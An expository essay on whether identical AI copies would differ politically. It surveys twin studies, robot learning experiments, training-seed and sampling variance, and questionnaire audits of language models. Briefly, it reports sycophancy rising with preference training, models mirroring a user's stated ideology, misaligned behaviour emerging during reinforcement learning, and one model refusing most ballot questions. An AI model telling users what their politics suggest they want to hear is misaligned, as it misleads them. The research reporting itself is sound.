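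Later work found similar results. An analysis led by Peter Hatemi combined data on more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) reports that it attributed 40% of the variation to genes, 18% to shared upbringing and 42% to individual experience. *On the genetic basis of political orientation*, a review by Dawes and Weinschenk (2020), also puts the genetic share at about 40%. These percentages describe differences across a population, not how much of any one person's opinion comes from genes.

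The share for individual experience is probably too high because it includes measurement error, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains. A twin who misread a question, for example, would add to it. Schwabe and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.81 for a similar 27-item scale, which implies that nearly a fifth of the variation in scores is measurement error. If that held for the Virginia twins, error would make up about half of the 35% that the table gives to individual experience for the overall score.

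Critics have mostly disputed the share attributed to genes. Parents, teachers and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and identical twins may see more of each other as adults. Either would make them more similar for reasons other than their genes. *Twin Studies of Political Behavior* argues that twin studies' dependence on assumptions is an important reason why molecular genetics has largely replaced them.

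Alford and colleagues reply that parents are often wrong about which kind of twins they have. Among twins whose parents believed they were identical, the pairs who really were identical were still more alike than the fraternal pairs. Twins who saw each other more often did not have more similar attitudes. Studies of twins raised apart also found a strong genetic influence, and one that Schwabe and colleagues cite put the genetic share of conservatism at 56%. Alford and colleagues add that if the method exaggerated genetic effects in general, it should have done so for party affiliation, but it found only a small genetic effect there.

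Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) later tested explanations based only on environment against new data and found little support for them. The test was not independent, because the team included all three researchers who wrote the 2005 study. Still, how twins are treated cannot easily explain, on its own, the evidence from twins who grew up apart.

This dispute has limited relevance to robots because it concerns how much of the twins' similarity comes from genes and how much from upbringing. The share attributed to individual experience depends only on how far the identical twins' correlation falls below 1. Whichever side is right, two people with the same genes, parents and birthday still differ considerably in their politics.

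Age complicates the comparison with fish and mice. Schwabe and colleagues cite research in which genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after about age 20. Alford and colleagues report that identical twins who live apart tend to become more alike in personality and behaviour generally as they grow older. One plausible reason is that adults choose their own friends, jobs and newspapers, and people with similar dispositions choose similar ones.

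This could also happen with copied robots. If a robot's choice of reading depends more on dispositions all copies share than on chance early experiences, two robots with different first weeks may still end up reading much the same things.

### One robot, many childhoods

The playground experiments of Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their colleagues come closer to the case of robots with the same design. *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (Oudeyer and Smith, 2016) describes a version in which a four-legged learning robot sat on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit with its leg. A second robot imitated the learner's sounds if the learner looked at it while making them. The learner, a Sony AIBO robot dog in the original experiments, could turn its head, bite, swing a leg and make sounds. At the start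 it had no information about what these actions would do.

Its program rewarded it for learning. Before each action, the robot predicted what its sensors would register afterwards, and it tracked how quickly its predictions improved for each kind of activity. It usually chose the activity where they were improving fastest, and sometimes it acted at random. Once it could predict the result of an activity well, its predictions had little room to improve, and it moved on to another. What it learned therefore largely determined what it did next, and so what it could learn after that.

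Most runs followed a similar order, though nobody had programmed it. The robot began with random movements and then practised one kind of movement at a time. Next it tried actions on the wrong objects, such as making sounds at the elephant. Finally it bit the elephant, hit the hanging toy and made sounds at the other robot.

Even with the same learning mechanism and initial settings, some robots went through the stages in a different order, and some behaved in qualitatively different ways. Oudeyer and Smith attribute these differences to chance, small physical variations, and the existence of several stable patterns of development that a robot can fall into.

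A physical run took most of a day, so the original team recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from the recordings and ran it 200 times. The simulation had only the two toys. In every run the robot could reliably bite one toy for a period, and in 78% it could hit the other for a period. Only 34% of runs went through the full sequence the team was looking for. In one unusual run, the robot concentrated on hitting first and biting later. The simulation removed most of the physical variation between runs, so the robots' own random choices were probably enough to make them develop differently.

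The runs differed more in the order in which the robots learned things than in what they eventually learned, at least for biting. A plausible reason is that a toy either moves or doesn't, so every robot gets the same correction. A robot's opinion on how many migrants the country should admit would get no such correction, so different early experiences might have more lasting effects on it. This is a guess, since the playground robots had no opinions of any kind.

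### Copying a genome and copying a grown mind

All of these individuals had to develop separately from the beginning. According to Alford and colleagues, a genome affects politics indirectly, through many genes that alter how strongly a person responds to particular surroundings. Schwabe and colleagues report that the Hatemi team also searched the genome for individual variants linked to political attitudes and found none that reached statistical significance. A genome contains no view on property tax, and an identical twin forms one over two decades or more, with a brain that has developed separately from the other twin's since before birth.

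Two copies of a robot leave the factory with the same weights, so they share a vocabulary, associations with the word "tax" and any tendency to favour one side. The nearest equivalent of a twin would be a second network trained from a different random seed. The playground robots also resemble separate training runs more than copies of a finished model, because each one started with almost nothing and selected its own training data.

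No human has ever been copied as an adult, so there is no direct precedent for the thousand robots. A closer comparison than twins would be one adult who lived the same year twice, once in a clinic and once on a farm. Most adults would probably hold much the same politics after either year, although an unusual year might change some of their views. The political views of recently copied robots are therefore likely to be more closely correlated than those of identical twins, who each have a vote despite their similarity.

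Experience also has a different effect on a robot with fixed weights, which can only add to its notes. The mice grew new neurons as they explored, and the playground robots revised their predictions after each action. If a manufacturer let each robot's weights change with its own experience, the animal studies would be a much better guide to how different the robots might become.

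## Experiments with retrained networks and repeated questions

Researchers can train one architecture on the same data many times with different random seeds to see how much robots with the same design and training would differ. They can also ask one trained model the same question many times to see how much robots with identical weights would differ through sampling alone.

### One hundred runs of BERT

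BERT is a network that Google released in 2018 to analyse text rather than write it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small output layer.

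The runs behaved much alike on new examples of the kind they were trained on. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

The researchers then tested the networks on sentence pairs that expose a shortcut. A network can do well on ordinary examples by answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, the worst run got every answer wrong and the best got 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

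### Underspecification

The shortcut seldom causes errors on ordinary training examples, so a run can reach about 84% with or without it. Researchers call this kind of training *underspecified*, because several solutions fit the data and chance determines which one a run finds. The resulting networks behave similarly on familiar material but can differ widely on anything else.

Training is like walking downhill across a landscape where height represents error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that BERT runs that relied on the shortcut ended up in a different valley from those that used grammar. Both valleys are about equally low, so ordinary test scores don't distinguish the two groups.

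If political opinions work the same way, two robots trained from different seeds would agree most on questions the training text covers thoroughly, such as those about income tax. They would be more likely to disagree on new questions, such as whether a robot should have legal standing.

A later experiment came closer to judgements of value by using *reward models*, networks that score answers by how much human raters would like them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from different seeds at each of three sizes, then trained each network five times on each of three rating tasks. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate. On one summarising task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

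When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Pairs that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so a good deal of the disagreement came from pretraining. Some of the candidates were probably close in quality, and preferring different ones is a milder disagreement than taking opposite sides on a tax.

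### Seeds in the pretraining of language models

BERT's runs all shared their pretrained weights, but in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied models that differed from the start. They trained small text-generating models at five sizes, using nine new seeds for each size. Together with five existing runs, this made 50 in all. The seed set both the starting weights and how the program shuffled and packed the training text.

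Total scores were stable across the 50 runs, except in two that had sudden jumps in error during training. Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. If a test has four options and models use them equally often, two models with that kappa give the same answer to roughly 62% of the questions.

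The largest of these models had 410 million weights, tiny by current standards. Small models often have to guess, and a guess can easily depend on the seed. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, the seed can make less difference. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of sorting requests in twelve languages, three seeds of the best training recipe scored between 95.7% and 96.9%, and any two gave different answers to only 2.7% of the items. Political questions seldom have a correct answer that could produce such agreement.

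Larger models seem to agree more even when there is no correct answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds at points throughout training. The predictions converged sharply, moved apart, and then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. Convergence was also less reliable for content words, on which a political position mostly depends, than for function words such as "the" and "of".

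### Seeds and political leaning

At least one team has directly measured political differences between seeds, though only in the later stages of training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with 200 American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on reworded versions of some of these questions. They varied the share of training answers that matched the Democratic majority from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

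Their score is the Democratic share of a model's answers that match either party's majority, so 0 is wholly Republican and 1 is wholly Democratic. The team trained every version with three seeds, which changed the order of the examples and other random elements. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. Changing the mix of training answers moved one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99, so a developer's choice of examples mattered far more than the seed.

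These figures probably understate how much the seed matters. All runs of a given model shared their pretrained weights, and a total score can hide differences in individual answers, as it did in PolyPythias. For example, two runs with different seeds could both score 0.5 but give opposite answers to half the questions.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable political test of large models pretrained from different seeds. van der Wal and colleagues compared gender bias in their small models. The scores varied a lot between seeds, but they attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. They also mention ten models from different seeds, each with 7 billion weights, that would suit such a study, but the team that trained them had not released them.

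Other work on later training suggests that some traits depend on the seed more than others. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instructions using three different seeds and tested them for human-like biases in reasoning. The bias scores varied moderately across seeds, somewhat more than scores on a general knowledge test.

Seeds can matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tracked when misaligned behaviour appeared in runs of 2,000 steps. In runs of the same model with different seeds, it appeared several hundred steps apart, and in some it never appeared. A plausible reason is that a model has to produce a behaviour by chance before training can reward it, and the reward then makes that behaviour more frequent,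 which is the same feedback as in the Pólya urn.

All these differences arise between training runs, so the thousand robots, which share one file, would not show them.

### How sampling produces variety

Suppose an interviewer asks a robot to complete the sentence "The tax on high incomes should...". Its model gives "rise" a probability of 80%, "stay" 15% and "fall" 5%. About 800 of 1,000 identical robots would say "rise", 150 "stay" and 50 "fall", and each would then give reasons for whichever answer it happened to give.

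Temperature changes the probabilities before the program draws from them. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, the program raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 2, it takes the square root of each probability before rescaling.

| Temperature | "rise" | "stay" | "fall" |
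|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 15% |

In this example a higher temperature produces plenty of variety, but real models are often much more one-sided. If "rise" beats "fall" by 999 to 1, a temperature of 2 only reduces the odds to about 32 to 1, so 31 robots in a thousand would answer "fall", up from one.

Raising the temperature can also make an answer incoherent, because it affects every word. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words and fragments, nearly all of which would be nonsense at any given point. Suppose 50,000 of these nonsensical options share a total probability of 1%. At a temperature of 2, their combined share rises to about 94%, and the sentence stops making sense.

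Programs usually prevent this by discarding unlikely words. A common filter called top-p, when set to 0.9, keeps only the most likely words whose combined probability reaches 90%. In the tax example, it would keep "rise" and "stay" but discard "fall", removing the least common opinion along with the words that would make the sentence ungrammatical.

Much of the remaining variation is between ways of saying the same thing, such as "rise", "increase" and "go up". *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work in which a higher temperature was only weakly related to how novel people found a text and was more strongly related to incoherence. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the meaning of the text generally changed most within a run at intermediate temperatures, and the highest setting could vary the wording without lasting changes in meaning.

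The evidence is mixed. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that higher temperatures reliably increased variety of meaning, but that the standard chat format, which separates the user's message from the model's reply, limited the gain. Repetition alone changes little, at least on political material. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models scored tweets and news three times, and the scores were identical in at least three quarters of cases.

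### The "Artificial Hivemind" study

The best-known study of repeated questions is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The team collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for slogans, stories and explanations. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and had each model answer each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The main analysis features 25 of the models.

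To compare so many answers, they used another model to turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They treated each list as an arrow in space and scored pairs of answers by the angle between their arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

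To measure intra-model repetition, the tendency of one model to give similar answers each time, the researchers averaged the similarity score over all pairs of a model's 50 answers to a request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They then raised the temperature to 2 and used a filter called min-p, which adapts to the model's confidence. Fewer pairs scored above 0.9, but 61.2% still scored above 0.8 and 81% above 0.7.

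Answers from different developers' models were nearly as similar. This *inter-model homogeneity* averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a range of phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

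### What the similarity scores can show

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of the study with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the models for metaphors on 12 topics. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the repetition persists, but they dispute how to interpret this figure.

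They object mainly to the comparison with unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, so they are similar even when they express different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the original comparison suggests.

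A simple count of ideas is easier to interpret. When asked for a metaphor about time, the newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers, as did 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are more uniform than people's would be.

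The objection matters even more for politics. One robot might argue that the tax should rise because the revenue outweighs the lost growth, and another that it should fall because the lost growth outweighs the revenue. Their answers would use nearly the same words and could easily score above 0.8. The study is good evidence that copies share favourite phrases and ideas, but its scores do not measure whether the copies take the same position.

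### Why training on human ratings narrows answers

Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters favour text to which an untuned model already assigns high probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Because of this *typicality bias*, a model can learn the raters' preferences perfectly and still become more conventional.

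The other problem would remain even if the raters had no such bias. In the standard method, which Eisenstein and colleagues describe, the difference between two answers' reward scores reflects how often raters prefer one to the other. The model is then trained to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, with the strength of the penalty set by a number λ.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of the tax and 40% prefer one against it, odds of 1.5 to 1. In theory, full training multiplies the model's original odds by 1.5 to the power 1/λ. If the model started evenly split and λ is 1, it ends up favouring the tax 60% of the time, matching the raters. If λ is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more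 generally that when groups of raters want different things, the majority's answer becomes far more likely than its support among the raters would justify.

A thousand robots from a country split 60 to 40 could therefore divide 980 to 20 without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of exaggeration. When their models answered directly, they leaned further towards the larger party than the training examples did. Some of these models had trained only by imitating example answers, without any ratings that compared answers, so ratings cannot be the only cause. Having the models reason before they answered brought their answers close to the proportions in the examples.

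Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that found that training by imitation preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it, until 40% to 79% of the questions in one test, TruthfulQA, produced answers with only one distinct meaning. TruthfulQA asks mainly about facts, so this uniformity may be good. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites another study that found a large loss of variety in the imitation stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation could leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

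Training on people's ratings can also make a model more likely to agree with its user. In *PRISM-X* (2026), training on people's preferences raised sycophancy scores by half a point on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered opinionatedness scores. Sycophantic copies of a robot might voice different politics in different homes, but those differences would come from their owners' opinions.

### Whether restored variety is disagreement

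Several methods bring some variety back without retraining. In *verbalized sampling*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one of them. Asking for a list makes the model set out alternatives to the most typical answer, which a request for one answer tends to get. Another method has the model reason in different languages. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as English at a temperature of 2.

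*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also proposes a training method that lets developers control the variety of a model's answers separately from how closely it keeps to its earlier behaviour. The method works much like temperature, but on whole answers rather than individual words, so it can make a minority answer more likely without making the sentences incoherent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether more variety on the usual measures means more ideas. They reworded their requests in five ways, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings made the answers' embeddings more varied. Among answers that fitted a single idea, the share expressing the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to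 chance, and about twice as many answers fitted no single idea. The models spread their answers more evenly over much the same ideas and varied the wording a lot.

Even a real spread of positions would not amount to disagreement between robots. Suppose a thousand copies each have an 80% chance of supporting the tax, and 200 of them oppose it on Monday. If the interviewer asks again on Tuesday and the robots have no record of Monday, about 160 of those 200 will support it, and about as many of Monday's supporters will oppose it. The totals on both days resemble those of a divided electorate, but no robot has a stable view that differs from the others'. In the terms of the fish experiments, all the variation is within individuals and the repeatability is zero.

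Memory could change this. If each robot saved Monday's answer and read it before replying on Tuesday, it might keep and defend a position it had first sampled by chance. Verbalized sampling would make those first answers more varied. But it may draw on what the model has learned about the range of human opinion, and a robot can list the positions people take without holding any of them.

### Errors that models from different developers share

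An owner who wanted real differences of opinion might instead buy robots that run on different developers' models. The benefit would depend partly on whether the models make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the main analysis counted only questions that both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture did so more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the benefit of switching developers may shrink as models improve.

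*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean that they erred independently, and it hardly changed without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from other research, so the comparison is rough. At a correlation of 0.77, the average of three equally good forecasts carries about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

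Models trained from different seeds can also share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models from different pretraining seeds worked better than combining models from the same pretraining seed. But sometimes every model in a group gave high marks to the same bad answer, such as a long reply that missed the question.

Models can differ more in their moral judgements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put the same scenarios to four models repeatedly. One model gave identical verdicts every time in 96.1% of scenarios, and DeepSeek did so in 86.6%. Two different models agreed on 70.8% of scenarios on average, ranging from 63.4% to 77.3%. Switching to another developer's model therefore changed far more verdicts than asking the same model again, and most of those differences would persist if the questions were repeated.

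## What political questionnaires show about language models

Most evidence about the politics of language models comes from questionnaires written for people. Researchers ask a model the questions, score its answers and compare the scores with an ideological scale, a parliament or a sample of the public. An interviewer could test a thousand robots the same way, but would need to know whether a score reflects the model or only the setting in which it answered.

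### How researchers give and score the tests

The best-known instrument is the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a set of 62 statements on economic, social and cultural issues. One is that nobody chooses their country of birth, so it is foolish to be proud of it. The respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. The test converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and 10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

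Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave this test and two similar ones to 26 models. They told each model that it was answering a standardised survey for academic research and had to return an answer code with no explanation. They submitted the codes to the official scoring pages, cleared the conversation and repeated the procedure ten times.

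Researchers can compare language models with real politicians using voting-advice questionnaires, which help voters find the candidates closest to them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. To measure agreement, Barmettler squares the gap on each question, averages the squares, divides by 100² and subtracts the result from 1. A "yes" against a "no" gives 0% agreement, but a "rather yes" against a "rather no" still gives 75%. A model that avoids strong answers will therefore agree fairly well with everybody.

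*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys to check whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. It measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move along the scale to make the two sets match, multiplied by how far they would have to move.

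Suppose 60% of Democrats favour a tax, 20% are neutral and 20% oppose it, while Republicans split 20–20–60. A model that always favours the tax is on average 0.6 steps from the Democrats (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) and 1.4 steps from the Republicans (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2), so it is closer to the Democrats on this question.

When researchers let a model answer freely, they often have another model score the replies. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses a scale that runs to 5, where a reply scores 1 if it presents only one side of an issue and 2 if it mostly presents that side. Refusals get a separate label.

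### How closely models cluster

Sakhawat and colleagues report that 96.3% of their models, or 25 of the 26, landed in the libertarian-left quadrant of the compass. Models in the same quadrant can still differ a good deal. On the economic axis, Grok 4 averaged −0.4, Claude 4 Sonnet −4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −6.5.

Those are different designs from different developers. Repeated runs of one model are a better guide to robots with the same weights and context, and their results were much closer together. A run of Claude 4 Sonnet typically fell within 0.1 points of that model's average, and a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the least steady models, fell within about one point of its average.

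The name of the quadrant is less reliable than the finding that models cluster in it. Across the models, scores on the compass's social axis barely correlated with attitudes to authority on another of the tests, SapplyValues (0.03), but did correlate with cultural progressivism (0.72). A "libertarian" score is therefore weak evidence of a model's view of state power. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored free-text replies instead, and all six of its models, including two from Anthropic, tended towards the liberal-authoritarian quadrant.

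A score near the centre can also mislead. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the answer format so that a model that ignored the content of the statements would score near the centre. Some small models that look moderate may therefore be ignoring the statements.

All 66 models that Barmettler analysed fell in one narrow region to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre. In four of the six parties, elected members were more spread out along the main left–right axis than the models were. Average agreement on the questionnaire was 92.3% among nineteen leading models from different families and 88.6% among politicians from the same party.

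*The Hidden Bias* (2025) found the same political lean in eight models and suggests that developers draw on similar, politically tilted text. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study that found that most of the political material in the training data leaned left.

Later training also affects a model's political answers. Sakhawat and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B's economic score moved from −0.5 to −4.2 after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The reward models that guide such training also favor some opinions over others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) scored survey answers with seven of them. Demographic groups ranked similarly across the seven by how well their answers matched the scores. Less educated people from the American South matched best, so the reward models are an unlikely source of a liberal lean.

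### A leaning that depends on the instrument

In a second experiment, Barmettler gave nine models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a yes or no answer to each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main condition, which left eight models.

On Smartvote, models generally agreed less with parties further to the right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77 between a party's left-right position and its agreement with the model. On the referendums the correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

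Barmettler's main explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects many concrete proposals will look centrist or centre-right even if it has no such leaning. Grok 4.20 answered yes to three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large to eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

The models also differed far more on the ballots than the questionnaire had suggested. When asked in German, the share of proposals they approved ranged from 6% (Grok) to 65% (Llama). GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9% of votes and Grok in 60.4%. Some models may have learned the results from their training text, although Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the winning side for votes held after a model's release.

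Sakhawat and colleagues also had the same 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles, and a model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its errors. If opinions are judged by conduct, a position that appears only on questionnaires is a weak candidate for one.

### Whether models reflect their makers

Barmettler cites a study by Buyl and colleagues that concluded, contrary to the clustering results, that models reflect the ideology of their creators. According to the study, Chinese models favour centralised government and Western models favour liberal democracy. Barmettler looked for such a divide on Smartvote and found that the developer's country made no detectable difference.

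Both findings can be true if a maker influences its model's answers only on certain subjects. Smartvote's questions cover subjects such as a Swiss minimum wage, on which a Chinese developer has little reason to steer its model. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about Xinjiang and the South China Sea. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, gave answers that supported the Chinese government's position on both, while the other eight models opposed it.

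The evidence is less clear for Western developers. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reviews reports that Grok is more conservative than other models, that Llama 4 leans about as far as Grok, and that Gemini is more centrist. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most left-wing economic score in Sakhawat and colleagues' study.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models on 20 role-played dilemmas, such as a city's decision to shelter migrants. Three models, including a version of Claude that was also among those tested, scored the replies from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven of the tested models averaged between 25 and 39, with a Llama model furthest to the left. Grok averaged −8, but its score varied so much between scenarios that it was not reliably different from zero. The scoring itself leaned left, since a deliberately balanced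 reply received about 16.

### How wording, language and argument move the answers

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists factors that earlier studies have found can change a model's measured position, including paraphrasing, the answer format, the order of the options, assigned personas and the identity of the user.

Alali and colleagues tested several such changes on nine models and 24 issues, including the ownership of Crimea and whether children should make the main decisions about their own lives. They first asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they added an argument against that stance, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated it into the languages of the countries concerned.

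The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. An opposing argument, usually a sentence or less, changed it in 45 of them, or 21%. For example, GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, then gave the opposite answer after a brief counterargument. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

The figure of 118 is hard to interpret as a measure of how firmly the models hold their opinions. All nine models supported equal rights for women, but a model that answers that question consistently may still change its answer on a disputed one. But every model also gave conflicting answers to plain paraphrases of at least one question, so some of the reversals were probably due to chance.

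Language had a large effect on models' stances on international disputes. When the two sides spoke different languages, the stance reversed from one language to the other in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Türkiye's in Turkish.

On domestic policy, the effect of language depends on the model. On the referendums Barmettler used, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages 97.9% of the time, and Mistral did so 50% of the time. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found few significant differences between five languages in the models that gave steady answers. Two robots running the same model, one in a German-speaking home and one in an Italian-speaking home, might therefore vote alike or differently, depending on which model they share.

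Changing one's mind after an argument could show openness to reasons. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models, most of them small, arguments for and against each compass statement. After an opposing argument in conversation, their answers moved by 0.96 to 1.44 points on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. The strength of an argument affected how often the models followed it, so they were not just reacting to being given an argument. Barmettler cites work in which other models under argumentative pressure kept their original stance on up to 95% of topics.

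### Ideological mimicry

Loaded words can change a model's answer even though they give no reason to change a view. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this *ideological mimicry*, a shift in a model's stance towards the politics that a user's words or background convey. They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and the other three were available only through their developers.

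The team built its baseline from national election surveys and compared three kinds of political cue:

- Terminology: one version of a question might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants".
- Premises: one version might stress the pressure that immigration puts on public services and the other its contribution to growth.
- The user's background: the question stayed the same, but a short biography gave the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, in 2,700 combinations.

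On a five-point scale, opposing terms moved the average stance by 0.74 points, and opposing premises moved it by 1.14. The premise result is harder to interpret, because agreeing that immigration strains services doesn't imply support for less immigration. Loaded terms can also slightly change a question's meaning, and people are sensitive to framing too.

Changing only the terminology reversed the side a model took in, on average, 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the other three. Those three differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

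The user's stated ideology affected the models' answers far more than any other part of the biography. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

Törnberg and Schimmel found an even larger effect from a single opening clause stating the questioner's identity. They collected 30,990 answers from six models and changed only that clause. On the 500 most partisan Pew questions, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of items when the questioner gave no identity. The share rose to 85–93% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican.

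Models may therefore assume a particular audience when they take the standard test. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher barely changed the scores, as one would expect if the models already assumed this. But a model would produce much the same results if it leaned left by default and deferred to anyone who declared a side, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real.

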